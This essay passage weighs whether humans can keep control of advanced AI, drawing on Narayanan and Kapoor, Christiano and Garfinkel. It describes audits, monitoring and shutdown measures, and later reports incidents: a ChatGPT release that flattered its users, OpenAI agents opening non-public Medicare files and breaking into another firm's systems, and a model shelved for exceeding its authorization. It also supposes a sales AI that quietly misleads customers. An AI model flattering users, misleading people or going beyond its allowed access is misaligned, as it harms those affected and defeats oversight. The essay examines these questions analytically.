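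Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control very capable AI without approving every decision. They agree with the pessimists that constant approval would either become a formality or lose out to a cheaper, less safe method. But companies can audit a system before they use it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it access only to what it needs, and build in automatic shutdowns. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can also monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share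 of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does.

AI auditors could make checking much cheaper, but AI would also give them more to check. Suppose a company can spend $10,000 a year on audits:

| Who makes the decisions | Decisions per year | Cost of checking one | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with human auditors | 10,000 | $100 | 1% |
| People, with AI auditors | 10,000 | $1 | 100% |
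| AI systems, with AI auditors | 1,000,000 | $1 | 1% |

The auditors may also miss faults they share with the systems they are checking. Commenters on Clarke's essay disagreed about how easy those systems would be to inspect. Shah argued that people can inspect a machine-learning system more thoroughly than a human brain. Another commenter replied that one can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post.

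#### Races to the bottom

Competition might push companies to skip these checks. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that industries have often raced to cut safety and that regulation has ended such races. American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators all neglected safety while other people suffered the consequences. Inspections, safety standards and legal liability then made the companies pay for the harm they caused, so neglecting safety no longer gave them an advantage.

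They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo has been cautious and leads in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Four companies (the other is Tesla) are too few to prove that safety brings success, but in this case AI companies did face the usual corrections, which seemed to work.

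Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. People can usually establish which company built a car that hit someone, but nobody can easily say how much of a country's growing anger an algorithm caused, and researchers still disagree. Regulators were slow, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendations. Christiano's examples, such as voters who can't tell whether a law has helped them, resemble social media much more than cars.

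Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that companies would trust a system with anything important if it relentlessly pursued one badly chosen objective. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be given more responsible work. They expect that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more useless than dangerous in the real world. This argument has the same weakness as Garfinkel's, because a company might give more responsibility to a sales system that quietly misleads customers.

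*AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this criticism by limiting their forecast. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's and people remain in control, and say they do not know what comes after it. Christiano's argument is mostly about that later period.

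Their own remedy is resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They later wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, not only for possible catastrophes. It requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that the American government's efforts so far have been underwhelming. They blame slow and cumbersome policymaking, which has little to do with AI, but a society that relies on resilience still needs its government to provide some of it.

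### How have AI developers responded to their own failures?

The companies that build AI offer an early test of both views, because correcting their failures also takes someone who notices them, finds the cause, wants a change and has the power to make it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users absurdly, and withdrew it within days. The problem was easy to notice because users could see the flattery in their own conversations, and many of them posted examples. OpenAI said afterwards that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company put proxy metrics ahead of their judgment and released the model because the test results looked good. OpenAI quickly reversed the decision after public ridicule, and it had the previous version ready to restore.

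People may take longer to discover a failure that users can't see. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. For most of that time, the Australian government could not have corrected anything, because OpenAI was the only organization in a position to tell it, and either did not know or had not yet done so.

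OpenAI has also accepted some costly delays. In August 2026 Axios reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July. The victim had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. In September the Associated Press reported another pause in training OpenAI's latest models, though news reports differ on which incident prompted it. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorization in internal tests.

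Garfinkel predicted something like this. The misconduct appeared while people could still stop it, and OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue to deal with it. Wells Fargo took twelve years to abandon its sales quotas, whereas OpenAI held back a model before the public had used it. But the pause was OpenAI's own decision, and it can resume when it chooses. A competitor that found the same fault in its own model could release the model anyway.

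Outside pressure is growing slowly. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the industry. Illinois will not have audits of AI developers until 2028.

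These failures were also easier to recognize than the ones Christiano fears. Opening private files and breaking into computers are plainly wrong, so nobody had to debate whether the agents' behaviour was good for society. A system that made a company richer by slightly misleading millions of people would be harder to recognize as harmful.

OpenAI could also pause because few people depended on the models it was holding back, so hospitals and payroll offices could run as before. If AI systems did most of the work in those places, a two-week pause would be more like a general strike, and whoever ordered it would need to be confident that continuing was worse.
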